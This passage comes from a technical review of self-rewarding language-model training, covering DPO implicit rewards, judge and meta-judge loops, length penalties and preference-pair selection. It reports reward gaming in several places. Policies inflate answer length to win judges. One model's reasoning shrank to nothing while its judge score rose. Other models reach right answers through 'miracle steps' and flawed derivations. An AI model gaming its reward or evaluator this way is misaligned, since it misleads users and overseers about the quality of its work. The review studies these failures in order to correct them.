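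The wording of the rubric mattered even more. Yuan and colleagues also tried a five-point rubric that describes each score as a separate category, so the judge picks one instead of adding up points. With the same model, agreement with the human rankings fell from 65.1% to 26.6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, but the correlation with the human rankings was also negative, so the model often put answers in the wrong order. This model had not been trained as a judge, and a trained judge may depend less on the wording.

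The model improved little at mathematics. GSM8K accuracy fell in both rounds, and the mathematics and logic requests in AlpacaEval showed no gain. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, the mathematics score rose only from 3.05 to 3.50. Yuan and colleagues think the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows, and that their prompts contained too little reasoning. The rubric probably contributed too, since none of its five points is explicitly for correctness.

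One of their published preference pairs shows what such a judge may reward instead. The prompt is a request for tips on taking better smartphone photos. Both answers list the same eight tips in nearly the same words, but the chosen answer ends with an extra paragraph of general encouragement. Pairs this similar can make the chosen answer lose probability under plain DPO. If the policy does learn from this pair, it learns to write a longer ending.

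### How much of the gain is length?

Answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that this may have contributed to the higher win rates. AlpacaEval now also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, reported both figures when they repeated the method with the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct:

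| Round | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

The ordinary win rate rose in every round, but the length-controlled win rate fell after the first round. By the third, it had lost almost all of its gain.

Other models gain more. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding raised Llama-3.1-8B's length-controlled win rate from 8.7% to 19.9%, while its mean response length grew from 1,324 to 1,882 characters. Its GSM8K accuracy still rose only from 53% to 55%.

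### DICE: implicit rewards with a length penalty

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the prompted judge with the implicit reward. Its method, DICE, starts from a model already trained with DPO on an ordinary preference dataset. In each round, the policy generates 16 candidates per prompt, and those with the highest and lowest implicit rewards form the preference pair. After training, the old policy becomes the new reference model.

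Used as it is, the implicit reward strongly favoured long answers. In the first round, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. DICE therefore subtracts a penalty for each character:

$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \lambda\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer in characters and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose one candidate has an implicit reward of 3.0 and is 2,000 characters long, and another has a reward of 2.4 and is 1,200 characters long. With a $\lambda$ of 0.001, their scores become 1.0 and 1.2, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

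To set $\lambda$, Chen and colleagues searched for the value that made the chosen and rejected answers as close as possible in length on average. The search is cheap, because each trial only re-ranks existing candidates and needs no training. It reduced the average difference from 1,031 characters to 21. They then compared this penalty with others in one round of training on Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral-7B:

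| Length penalty | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 15.9% | 2,600 |
| Value found by the search | 17.7% | 19.0% | 1,848 |
| Twice that value | 10.8% | 14.9% | 1,185 |

The ordinary win rate was highest without a penalty, so relying on that figure alone would have led to the wrong setting. Doubling the penalty lowered both win rates, presumably because the labels then favoured answers that were too short to be useful.

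DICE also guards against labelling errors by mixing in pairs from the original preference dataset, a technique called experience replay. From the second round on, the reference model in the implicit reward is the policy from one round earlier, so the score measures what the latest round of training made more probable, including any errors it introduced. The labels on the replayed pairs do not depend on the current policy. In experiments on Zephyr-7B, an equal mix of original and newly generated pairs worked best.

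Two rounds of DICE raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate from 12.7% to 20.7%, and that of a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B from 18.2% to 27.6%. With a prompted judge instead of the implicit reward, the two models reached 14.1% and 21.8%. This comparison somewhat favours DICE, because the prompted judges had no training in judging and no length correction. Chen and colleagues also chose beta for each method by its AlpacaEval score, so the benchmark was not entirely separate from the training. They saw no steady improvement beyond three rounds.

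### Which score is more accurate?

Chen and colleagues tested the implicit reward against GPT-4o's labels on 500 pairs of the policy's own answers. It matched 69.8% of the labels. A separate reward model trained on the same preference data matched 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 preferences matched 65.6%.

Other studies find implicit rewards less accurate than separate reward models. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to how each score is computed. A separate reward model computes its score from an internal vector that represents the whole answer. Two paraphrases have similar vectors, so learning to score one highly also raises the score of the other. An implicit reward adds up the log-ratios of individual tokens. Raising it for one answer makes that answer's tokens more probable, but may leave a paraphrase's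 score unchanged or even lower it.

To test this explanation, they trained both types of reward model from the same six language models on the same data. The implicit rewards were usually less accurate than the separate reward models on paraphrased or translated answers, and also on new answers similar to those in the training data. On mathematics and code, which the training data did not focus on, the implicit rewards did as well or better. A judge trained to reply "Yes" to good answers, with the probability of "Yes" as its score, behaved much like the separate reward models. This suggests that a trained judge depends less on exact wording than an implicit reward does.

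On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on varied preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama model ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.0% for the best separate reward model listed with it. The two models differ in their training data, so the type of score does not explain the whole gap. DICE's better result may come from testing the implicit reward on the policy's own answers, or from a weak comparison model.

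A prompted judge can be worse still if the model is small. Zhou and colleagues gave Mistral-7B 2,000 examples of judging, but it ranked only about half of the pairs correctly on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached about 60%. The 2024 paper on the CREAM method had already reported that 7B models judge poorly. In Mistral-7B, the judge and the implicit reward disagreed on about half of the new pairs in every round, as two unrelated scores would.

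The implicit reward labelled pairs better than the judge in this case. Three rounds with it raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 10.7% to 14.2%, while three rounds with the judge left it at 10.7%. An outside reward model did slightly better, with 15.9%. When the two internal scores agreed on a pair, they were right more often than either was alone. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained the model to make the scores agree and used only the pairs on which they did. They also penalised length in the last round, and reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.9%. Answers still doubled in length, from 953 to 1,941 characters.

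### Meta-Rewarding: training the judge as well

In self-rewarding training, the judge improves only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds preference pairs made of judgements. The policy writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each answer 11 times. The method selects the answer whose scores vary most, on the assumption that the judge is least certain about it. The same model, acting as a meta-judge, compares the judgements of that answer two at a time and decides which follows the rubric better. It makes each comparison in both orders, because models tend to favour a particular position. The judgement with the best record is paired as chosen with the worst as rejected, and DPO trains the model on this pair together with the ordinary pairs.

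The method also changes how the ordinary pairs are formed. Rather than always choosing the highest-scored answer, it chooses the shortest one whose score lies in a top band:

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min} \;\le\; S \;\le\; S_{\max}$$

If the best score is 4.8, the worst is 2.8 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the top band runs from 4.0 to 4.8. The rejected answer is the longest one in the bottom band, from 2.8 to 3.6. Length therefore matters only among answers with similar scores, whereas the penalty in DICE applies to every candidate. When $\rho$ is zero, this becomes the ordinary best-against-worst rule.

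Four rounds of training raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 39.4%. Supervised training on judging examples had already brought the model to 25.5%, and self-rewarding with the same kind of length rule reached 35.5% without a meta-judge, so training the judge with a meta-judge accounts for about four points of the gain. The mean response length rose only from 1,943 to 2,003 characters, but the researchers had to raise $\rho$ from zero to 0.4 during training to keep it there.

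The evidence that the judge itself improved is weak. Its agreement with human rankings was 63.2% before the loop and 57.7%, 66.6%, 63.4% and 63.0% after the four rounds. On 170 pairs labelled by GPT-4, it agreed with 57.4% of the labels after the last round, compared with 53.0% for the judge from ordinary self-rewarding. That difference is about eight pairs and could easily be due to chance.

The meta-judge also became more biased towards higher scores. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. As a result, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from very good ones. The last two rounds of training used only pairs of answers.

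### Judges in the loop since 2025

A judge can avoid this kind of circularity by training on pairs whose order does not depend on its own scores. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses three models: one writes tasks, one answers them, and a separate reward model acts as the judge. The judge trains on two kinds of pairs. In the first kind, an answer from the answering model is ranked above one from the task-writing model, which was not trained to answer tasks. In the second, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is ranked above one written in a single attempt.

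The answering model trains by reinforcement learning on the judge's scores, not by DPO. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the rival methods got worse after two. It also did better with a retrained judge than with a frozen one. The labels still depend on assumptions. An assembled answer is likely to be longer as well as better, so the judge could learn from these pairs to reward length.

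Whether a policy needs an outside judge seems to depend on the set-up. Wang and colleagues found that self-rewarding worked clearly better with a 13-billion-parameter outside judge than with the policy judging itself, while a 6-billion-parameter judge made little difference. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned almost as much from its own judgements as from those of models with up to 30 billion. That method extracts a more detailed signal from each judgement than a single score, which may be why a weak judge was enough.

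Self-judging can now also help with mathematics. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge built from the same underlying model supplied the reward for 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 72.2% to 75.5%. It reached 76.8% when the reward took better account of how certain the judge was, compared with 76.9% using an answer key and 72.8% using random rewards. This judge assessed mathematical solutions, which the 2024 rubric was not designed for.

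Length remains a problem, and correcting for it can go too far. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a model against a judge with an added reward for the shortest reasoning. The average reasoning text shrank from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score rose. DICE avoids such a direct incentive because its penalty favours equal lengths within each pair rather than the shortest possible answer.

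### When a language model is also the evaluator

A win rate on AlpacaEval measures how often one language model prefers the answers of another. If the evaluator and the judge used in training favour the same superficial features, the policy can learn those features and win more often without giving better answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects only for length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on answers that differed in one such feature at a time, and found that the models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases.

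Evaluators also tend to favour their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found this bias in reasoning models as well as ordinary ones, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it even when judges follow a detailed rubric. On two of the second study's benchmarks, the bias was stronger for longer answers. In a self-rewarding loop, the policy writes all the candidates, so the bias cannot separate them by author. On AlpacaEval, however, GPT-4 Turbo judges other models' answers against its own. This probably lowers every model's win rate, but a policy could recover some of the loss by learning to write more like GPT-4 Turbo.

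Win rates are also a poor guide to correctness. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the win rate doubled while accuracy on school mathematics fell. Human raters also preferred the answers from later rounds, but the test covered only 50 requests, the raters were the researchers themselves, and they did not correct for length. The raters did not know which model had written each answer, but they could still have preferred the longer one.

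Some newer studies use several evaluators. *EvoRS* (2026) reports the average score from three models by different developers, none of which receives any information about the method that produced an answer. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one model's preferences, but it cannot remove a bias that all three share.

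## Which two candidates to pair

Five scored candidates make ten possible pairs, and most methods train on only one. Pairing the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest-scoring one gives the label that is least likely to be wrong, but training on another pair may improve the policy more.

### The rules applied to five answers

Suppose we sample five answers to the rainbow prompt from the policy and score them with a reward model. The policy has already had one round of DPO, so each answer also has an implicit reward. Only differences within a column matter.

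| Answer | Score | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: clear and correct | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| B: correct but long-winded | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| C: correct but too technical for a child | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| D: lively, with the colours in the wrong order | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| E: breaks off after one sentence | 4.0 | 0.0 |

| Rule | Pair it picks | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | any of the ten, for example B over C | 0.8 |
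| Best against worst | A over E | 4.0 |
| Best against a middling answer | A over C | 1.0 |
| Score gap of at least 2 | A, B, C or D over E | 2.2 to 4.0 |
| Largest implicit-reward margin | D over E | 2.2 |
| Most left to learn | A over D | 1.8 |

Selecting by implicit-reward margin pairs the answer whose probability rose most in earlier training with the one whose probability rose least, without using the reward model. Here the pair is D and E. The label is right, since D is better, but training on the pair can make the wrong order of colours more probable.

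Selecting the pair with the most left to learn requires comparing the two columns. The reward model scores A 1.8 above D, but the policy's implicit reward for A is 1.0 below D's, so the policy's margin is 2.8 short of the reward model's. No other pair has a larger shortfall. The shortfall for A and E is 2.0, because the policy already favours A by half of the score gap.

A wide score gap protects against scoring errors. Errors of up to half a point in each score could reverse the ranking of A and B, but not of A and E. However, E differs from A in almost every respect, so the policy can reduce the loss by learning not to stop after one sentence, a mistake it may rarely make anyway. By contrast, it has to learn the order of the colours to tell A from D.

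### Extreme pairs for a reward model

Some of the best results for the best-against-worst rule come from training reward models rather than policies. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) trained a preference model on half of a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For each post in the other half, a language model wrote 64 summaries, and the preference model picked the best and the worst through a knockout tournament. The researchers then trained a new reward model on an equal mix of human comparisons and these extreme pairs.

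They compared this with other ways of forming the added pairs. The win rate below is how often the reward model's top-ranked summary out of 64 beats a single ordinary summary, according to a separate preference model.

| Pairs added to the human comparisons | Agreement with human labels | Win rate of the top-ranked summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two samples, whichever way the model ranks them | 70.2% | 85.0% |
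| Best of 64 against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best of 64 against worst of 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

With only two samples per post, the preference model has to label every pair, including the close ones, and the extra data was slightly harmful. Label accuracy, as judged by GPT-4, rose with the number of samples per post.

Although each pair already contained the extremes for its post, discarding the pairs on which the preference model was least confident improved the results further. Pace and colleagues also tried discarding the pairs whose summaries the language model was least likely to write. This raised agreement with human labels less than the confidence cut-off did, but made the reward model better at picking out the best summaries. The likelihood cut-off becomes more useful as the number of samples grows, because the extreme summaries become less typical of the model.

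Pace and colleagues also proved that if the preference model's probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones for every pair, the label of the extreme pair is right with a probability of at least $1-2\varepsilon$ as the number of samples grows without limit. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 gives at least 90%. The condition has to hold for the extreme pairs too, but selecting the highest score tends to pick answers that the preference model overrates. Pace and colleagues saw no sign of this problem with up to 64 samples.

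These results may not carry over to a policy, because a reward model has to recognise even rare bad answers, whereas a policy mainly needs to stop writing the bad answers it actually writes.

### How many candidates, and which one to reject

When training a policy, pairing the best candidate with the worst can work less well as more candidates are drawn. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled up to 400 answers per prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a public reward model, and ran one round of DPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, best-against-worst pairing gave a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 45.2% with 5 candidates, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

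If the scores follow a normal distribution, the gap between the best and worst candidates averages about 2.3 standard deviations with five candidates and about 5.5 with 200. To find out which end of the range caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues picked seven points in each prompt's scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations either side of the mean. Using 200 candidates per prompt, they trained each of four starting models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings. They repeated some runs with 400 candidates. The results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the best of 400 as the chosen answer. The model scored 23.8% before training.

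| Rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4% |

The best of 400 is therefore a good chosen answer, and the damage comes from rejecting the very worst. In this table, rejecting an answer anywhere from two standard deviations below the mean up to the mean works about equally well, although Xiao and colleagues call the lower point crucial. A difference of one point between single training runs means little. With hundreds of candidates, a middling answer is a reasonable one to reject. A small gap between the chosen and rejected answers is much worse, because both are then good and the policy learns to avoid one of them.

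Rejecting the answer nearest to three or four standard deviations below the mean did no better than rejecting the lowest-scoring one. The lowest of 200 draws from a normal distribution usually lies less than three standard deviations below the mean, so these rules mostly pick the same answer.

It is less clear why using the worst answer in a pair helps so little. Training on the pairs with the largest reward gaps gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting. They also argue that a very large reward gap saturates the loss, but the DPO loss never uses the reward model's scores. More likely, the worst of 400 answers has some glaring fault, and the policy can separate the pair by learning that fault alone.

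Their remedy is to use the best of all the candidates as the chosen answer and the worst of a random five as the rejected one. The worst of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, well inside the range that works. With this rule, all four models improved as the number of candidates rose from 5 to 200, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly after 100.

The gain is modest for the computation it takes. Rejecting at two standard deviations with 400 candidates beat the ordinary rule with five by about four points, but took 80 times as many samples. With five candidates, the two rules pick the same pair. Meng and colleagues' 2024 paper on a loss called SimPO had already reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five candidates, so the details of training can matter as much as the choice of pair.

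### Selecting by the policy's own margin

*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the implicit-reward margin to choose prompts as well as candidates. It starts with ordinary DPO on a public preference dataset. In each later round, it calculates the current policy's margin on every pair in that dataset and keeps the 70% with the largest margins. The policy also generates new candidates, which SeRA pairs by implicit reward, as DICE does. SeRA then adds the new pairs with the largest margins until the training set is back to its original size.

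SeRA's benefit depended on the model. TinyLlama-1.1B won 3.2% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo after iterative DPO and 5.1% after SeRA, with Claude 3 as the evaluator. Mistral-7B won 19.7% after iterative DPO and 19.5% after SeRA. It reached 27.3% only when Ko and colleagues added twice as many generated pairs as the original dataset held. That training set was 2.7 times as large as the one for iterative DPO, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection. Adding three times as many generated pairs as the original dataset held gave slightly worse results than adding twice as many.

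Selection had a clearer benefit when some labels were wrong. SeRA's lead over DPO on TinyLlama was much larger after Ko and colleagues reversed 20% or 40% of the dataset's labels at random than with the original labels. If the policy has learned roughly what people prefer, a pair with a reversed label tends to have a negative margin, so SeRA drops it. But SeRA also drops correctly labelled pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way, because their margins are negative too. The DPO loss gives such pairs the most weight.

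The policy's implicit margin is also a poor substitute for a reward model's margin. *Less is More* (2025) reports that the two correlate only weakly, and that some pairs with a large positive implicit margin had a strongly negative margin under an external reward model. Reward models also disagree with each other. A best-against-worst pair chosen with one can be ambiguous under another that does about equally well on RewardBench. To address this, *Less is More* converts several margins to probabilities and combines them.

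In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the disagreement to select pairs. Their measure, alignment potential, is the gap between the policy's current margin and the target margin set by the reward scores, as in the last rule of the worked example. Selecting pairs by alignment potential produced better models than selecting by either margin alone, including when the model had generated the pairs itself.

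SeRA and alignment potential can make opposite choices. In the worked example, SeRA would avoid the pair A over D because the policy favours D, and alignment potential selects it for the same reason. The right choice depends on whether the reward model's scores are correct. If it has scored D incorrectly, alignment potential selects a mislabelled pair. Alignment potential therefore needs a reward model that is reliable on the pairs where it contradicts the policy, while SeRA is safer when many labels are wrong.

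### Pairs from thirty other models

The broadest comparison of selection rules uses answers from other models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to about 60,000 prompts from 30 open models with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters. A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. The study applied nine selection rules to the same prompts and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset. The table gives the gains for six of the rules, in percentage points averaged over four benchmarks. IPO is the loss with a fixed target margin, and SimPO compares average log-probabilities per token without a reference model.

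| Rule | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | Gain with DPO | Gain with IPO | Gain with SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 12.3 | 16.6 |
| Best of four against a random one of the rest | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 13.5 | 18.1 |
| Best against worst of 30 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| Predicted best against predicted worst | 4.8 | 2.0 | 12.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| Two answers both predicted to be the best | 4.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 12.8 | 10.3 |
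| A 32-billion-parameter model against a 0.6-billion one | 4.5 | 2.9 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 14.5 |

Pairing the two answers predicted to be best gives excellent chosen answers, but DPO improves the model less with these pairs than with random ones. Melikidze and colleagues explain that a comparison between two strong answers is ambiguous and gives a weak, noisy signal. The DPO loss makes this worse because, at the start of training, it pushes down a rejected answer with a score of 4.6 just as hard as one with a score of 1.6.

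Predicting which answers are best and worst reduces labelling, because the judge scores only two answers per prompt instead of 30. A small reward model that estimates its own uncertainty makes the predictions. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better than 60,000 random ones.

The average score obscures some of the harm from extreme pairs. Pairing the best output with the worst raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 28.9 points but lowered the score for following formatting instructions by 1.6. Excluding AlpacaEval 2, the average gain with DPO was 5.2 points for these pairs and 3.6 for random pairs. With SimPO, random pairs did about as well as best-against-worst pairs, given that changing the random seed alone moved the average by around 1.5 points, but only with the large dataset.

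The success of best against worst with DPO appears to contradict the results of Xiao and colleagues. The number of candidates may explain the difference, since 30 is close to the 20 at which their best-against-worst results peaked. The source of the answers also differs. The worst of 30 answers from different models is often a normal answer from a weak model, whereas the worst of 400 from one model is an outlier. Weak models make similar mistakes on many prompts, so a model can learn something general from rejecting their answers.

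Candidates from a single policy are more alike than those from 30 models, which can reduce the gain from pairing the predicted best with the predicted worst. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, this gain fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With a pool of the five largest and five smallest, it was 9.0. A strong policy that samples only its own answers may also produce too few clearly worse ones.

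### Rejected answers from smaller models

One way to get worse answers is to have a smaller model write them. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They first gave each model supervised training on programming solutions by GPT-4o, then trained it with DPO on 24,248 new problems, with a GPT-4o solution as the chosen answer for each. A program checked that the chosen solutions passed their tests and that every rejected solution failed at least one, so only the source of the rejected solutions varied.

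The table shows the share of new problems solved, averaged over four sampled attempts.

| Training | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 55.6% | 60.2% | 62.9% | 65.2% |
| More supervised training, on the chosen solutions | 56.3% | 60.9% | 64.5% | 65.0% |
| DPO, rejecting the model's own solutions | 52.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| DPO, rejecting those of the best smaller model | 58.5% | 62.6% | 65.5% | 67.5% |

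The last row uses whichever smaller model worked best, but all 18 combinations with a smaller Qwen model beat rejecting the model's own solutions. Generating the smaller models' solutions also took only 1% to 50% as much computation as generating solutions from the untrained model of the same size. The damage from rejecting a model's own solutions depended partly on how the model was tested. When the 14B model always wrote the most probable next token instead of sampling, DPO on its own mistakes raised its score from 61.7% to 63.3%, though rejecting the 3B model's solutions raised it further, to 64.3%.

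This seems to contradict a main argument for the loop, that a policy learns most from its own current mistakes. Cai and colleagues therefore tested how much the particular mistakes matter. The 14B model scored 60.9% with meaningless text as the rejected answers, no better than with supervised training on the chosen solutions. It scored 62.0% with wrong solutions to other problems, and 62.6% with wrong solutions to the right problem. So more than half of the gain over meaningless text came from rejecting bad code in general.

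They also found that rejected solutions worked better when the policy was less likely to write them. For each problem, they drew eight wrong solutions from one source and selected for either low or high probability under the reference model, keeping length and the share of tests passed nearly equal. With solutions from a 1.5B model, the less probable ones gave 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for the more probable ones. A probable wrong solution often shares most of its code with a right one, so lowering its probability may also lower the probability of good solutions, as with the near-identical answers that Razin and colleagues studied.

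An answer with low probability does not necessarily have a low score. Xiao and colleagues selected rejected answers by score and found that using the lowest-scoring ones did harm, while Cai and colleagues compared solutions that failed the same number of tests. Both sets of results favour rejecting a genuine attempt that is clearly worse than the chosen answer, and neither favours rejecting near misses. Meaningless text and the worst of 400 answers were both poor choices for the rejected answer.

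It is less clear whether using smaller models to write the rejected answers would help in a loop where the policy writes the chosen ones. In these experiments, a stronger model wrote the chosen solutions, so the policy could still learn from them regardless of which solutions were rejected. If the policy writes the chosen answer and a small model writes the rejected one, training can lower the loss just by separating the two models' styles. Later work found this weakness in self-play fine-tuning. Selecting a less probable wrong answer from the policy's own candidates avoids that problem. Cai and colleagues found that selecting less probable wrong answers helped even when they came from the untrained version of the 14B model itself.

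## The label errors that survive selection

A wide score gap makes a label more reliable, but part of every gap is judge error. A simple model of a judge shows how large that part is and why drawing more candidates does not reduce it.

### How much of the gap is error

Suppose the true quality of the candidates for a prompt is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is this quality plus a normally distributed error that has the same standard deviation and is independent of quality.

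For two randomly chosen candidates, the judge's label is wrong if the difference in error has the opposite sign from the difference in quality and is larger in magnitude. The signs are opposite half of the time. The difference in error is also larger half of the time, because both differences have the same distribution. So the judge labels 25% of random pairs wrongly.

Now suppose the two scores differ by $g$. Quality and error contribute equally on average, so the expected difference in quality is $g/2$. The actual difference varies around that value with a standard deviation of 1, and the label is correct if it is above zero. With $\Phi$ for the normal cumulative distribution function,

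$$P(\text{label correct}\mid g) = \Phi(g/2)$$

| Candidates | Typical gap, best against worst | Chance of a correct label at that gap | Part of the gap due to quality | Part due to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 | 93% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 98% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 64 | 6.6 | over 99.9% | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Some prompts have smaller gaps than the typical prompt, so accuracy over all best-against-worst pairs is slightly lower, about 89% with four candidates and 96% with eight.

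The last two columns grow together. However many candidates the policy writes, half of the average gap is judge error. Random errors do little harm, because they follow no feature that the policy could learn from thousands of pairs. But suppose the error is entirely a bias towards long answers, so that the score is quality plus length, each measured in standard deviations. Quality and length then affect the score equally, so with eight candidates and a typical gap, the chosen answer has a 98% chance of being the better one and the same chance of being the longer one. A policy could fit the labels equally well by learning to write longer answers. Selection has made length a better predictor of the label as well as making the labels more accurate.

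A better judge reduces the share of error. If the errors are half as wide as the differences in quality, they make up a fifth of the gap, however many candidates there are. This fits a result from Pace and colleagues, whose extreme pairs improved a reward model more when the model that picked them started out better. Averaging repeated judgements also helps, but it reduces only the part of the error that changes between runs. If that part is half of the error variance, averaging 11 judgements lowers the error's share of the gap from 50% to 35%, and more judgements can't lower it below a third.

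The model assumes that candidates always differ in quality and that judge errors are no more common on hard prompts than on easy ones. Both assumptions are often false for real prompts and judges.

### Forced choices between equally good answers

If all the candidates for a prompt are equally good, their scores differ only because of scoring error. Four such candidates still have a typical gap of 2.1 between the highest and lowest scores, compared with 2.9 when quality varies too. Requiring a minimum gap therefore removes some of these pairs but keeps many.

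When two answers are equally good, a label that prefers one is wrong, but the DPO loss still trains the model to favour that answer. Slight biases in the judge also matter far more for these pairs, because a tenth of a point added for a longer answer can decide the label between equal answers but will rarely overturn a real difference in quality.

Such prompts can be common. Yuan and colleagues dropped about half of their second-round prompts because of ties. An implicit reward would have turned nearly all of those prompts into pairs. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, most pairs also consisted of two refusals.

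### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Checking only the final answer does not separate sound solutions from those that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The share of right answers that come from faulty reasoning depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose that, on both an easy problem and a hard one, the policy reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning in 3% of its attempts. If it solves the easy problem soundly in 80% of attempts and the hard one in 2%, faulty reasoning accounts for fewer than 4% of the right answers on the easy problem and 60% on the hard one.

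Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions step by step and mark those with a right answer but a flawed derivation. Among solutions with right answers, the flawed share rose with problem difficulty. Drawing more samples did not eliminate these flawed solutions, even when a reward model with 72 billion parameters picked the best of 256. Training mattered more than size, since a specialised mathematical model with 1.5 billion parameters produced them at a lower rate than Llama-3.1-70B, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors. GPT-4o detected the flawed solutions poorly, so filtering with a model of that generation would have left many in place.

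Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a model that had learned from exactly this kind of signal. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning with a reward for the right final answer and nothing else, then sorted the flaws in its correct answers:

| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
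| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct value after steps that do not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Error without effect | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

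Miracle steps probably come partly from memory. When the researchers made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most probable for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. A reward for the final answer strengthens this shortcut as much as it strengthens a proper derivation.

Stronger models make these mistakes less often. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems on which every correct answer from their own model had rested on flawed reasoning. On these problems, GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. These rates apply only to problems chosen to provoke flawed reasoning. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and o4-mini.

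Right answers with invalid reasoning may be rare on easier problems. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that they are extremely rare on MATH-500, because there are so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom arrives at the right one. Readers also differ on what counts as invalid, and only a strict reader would include an unchecked division by zero. When models judged pairs of answers, however, the same paper found that they often picked the better answer while giving a critique that did not match the human one. Judging has only two possible labels, so bad reasoning can easily lead to the right one.

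In a preference pair, a solution that reaches the right answer by luck is usually still better than one with a wrong answer, so the label may be correct. But the policy can learn bad reasoning from the chosen text, especially when the loss includes an NLL term. To remove the incentive for lucky solutions, Mang and colleagues scored the whole solution against a list of criteria written for each problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer and more detailed derivations.

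### Wrong answers that win the vote

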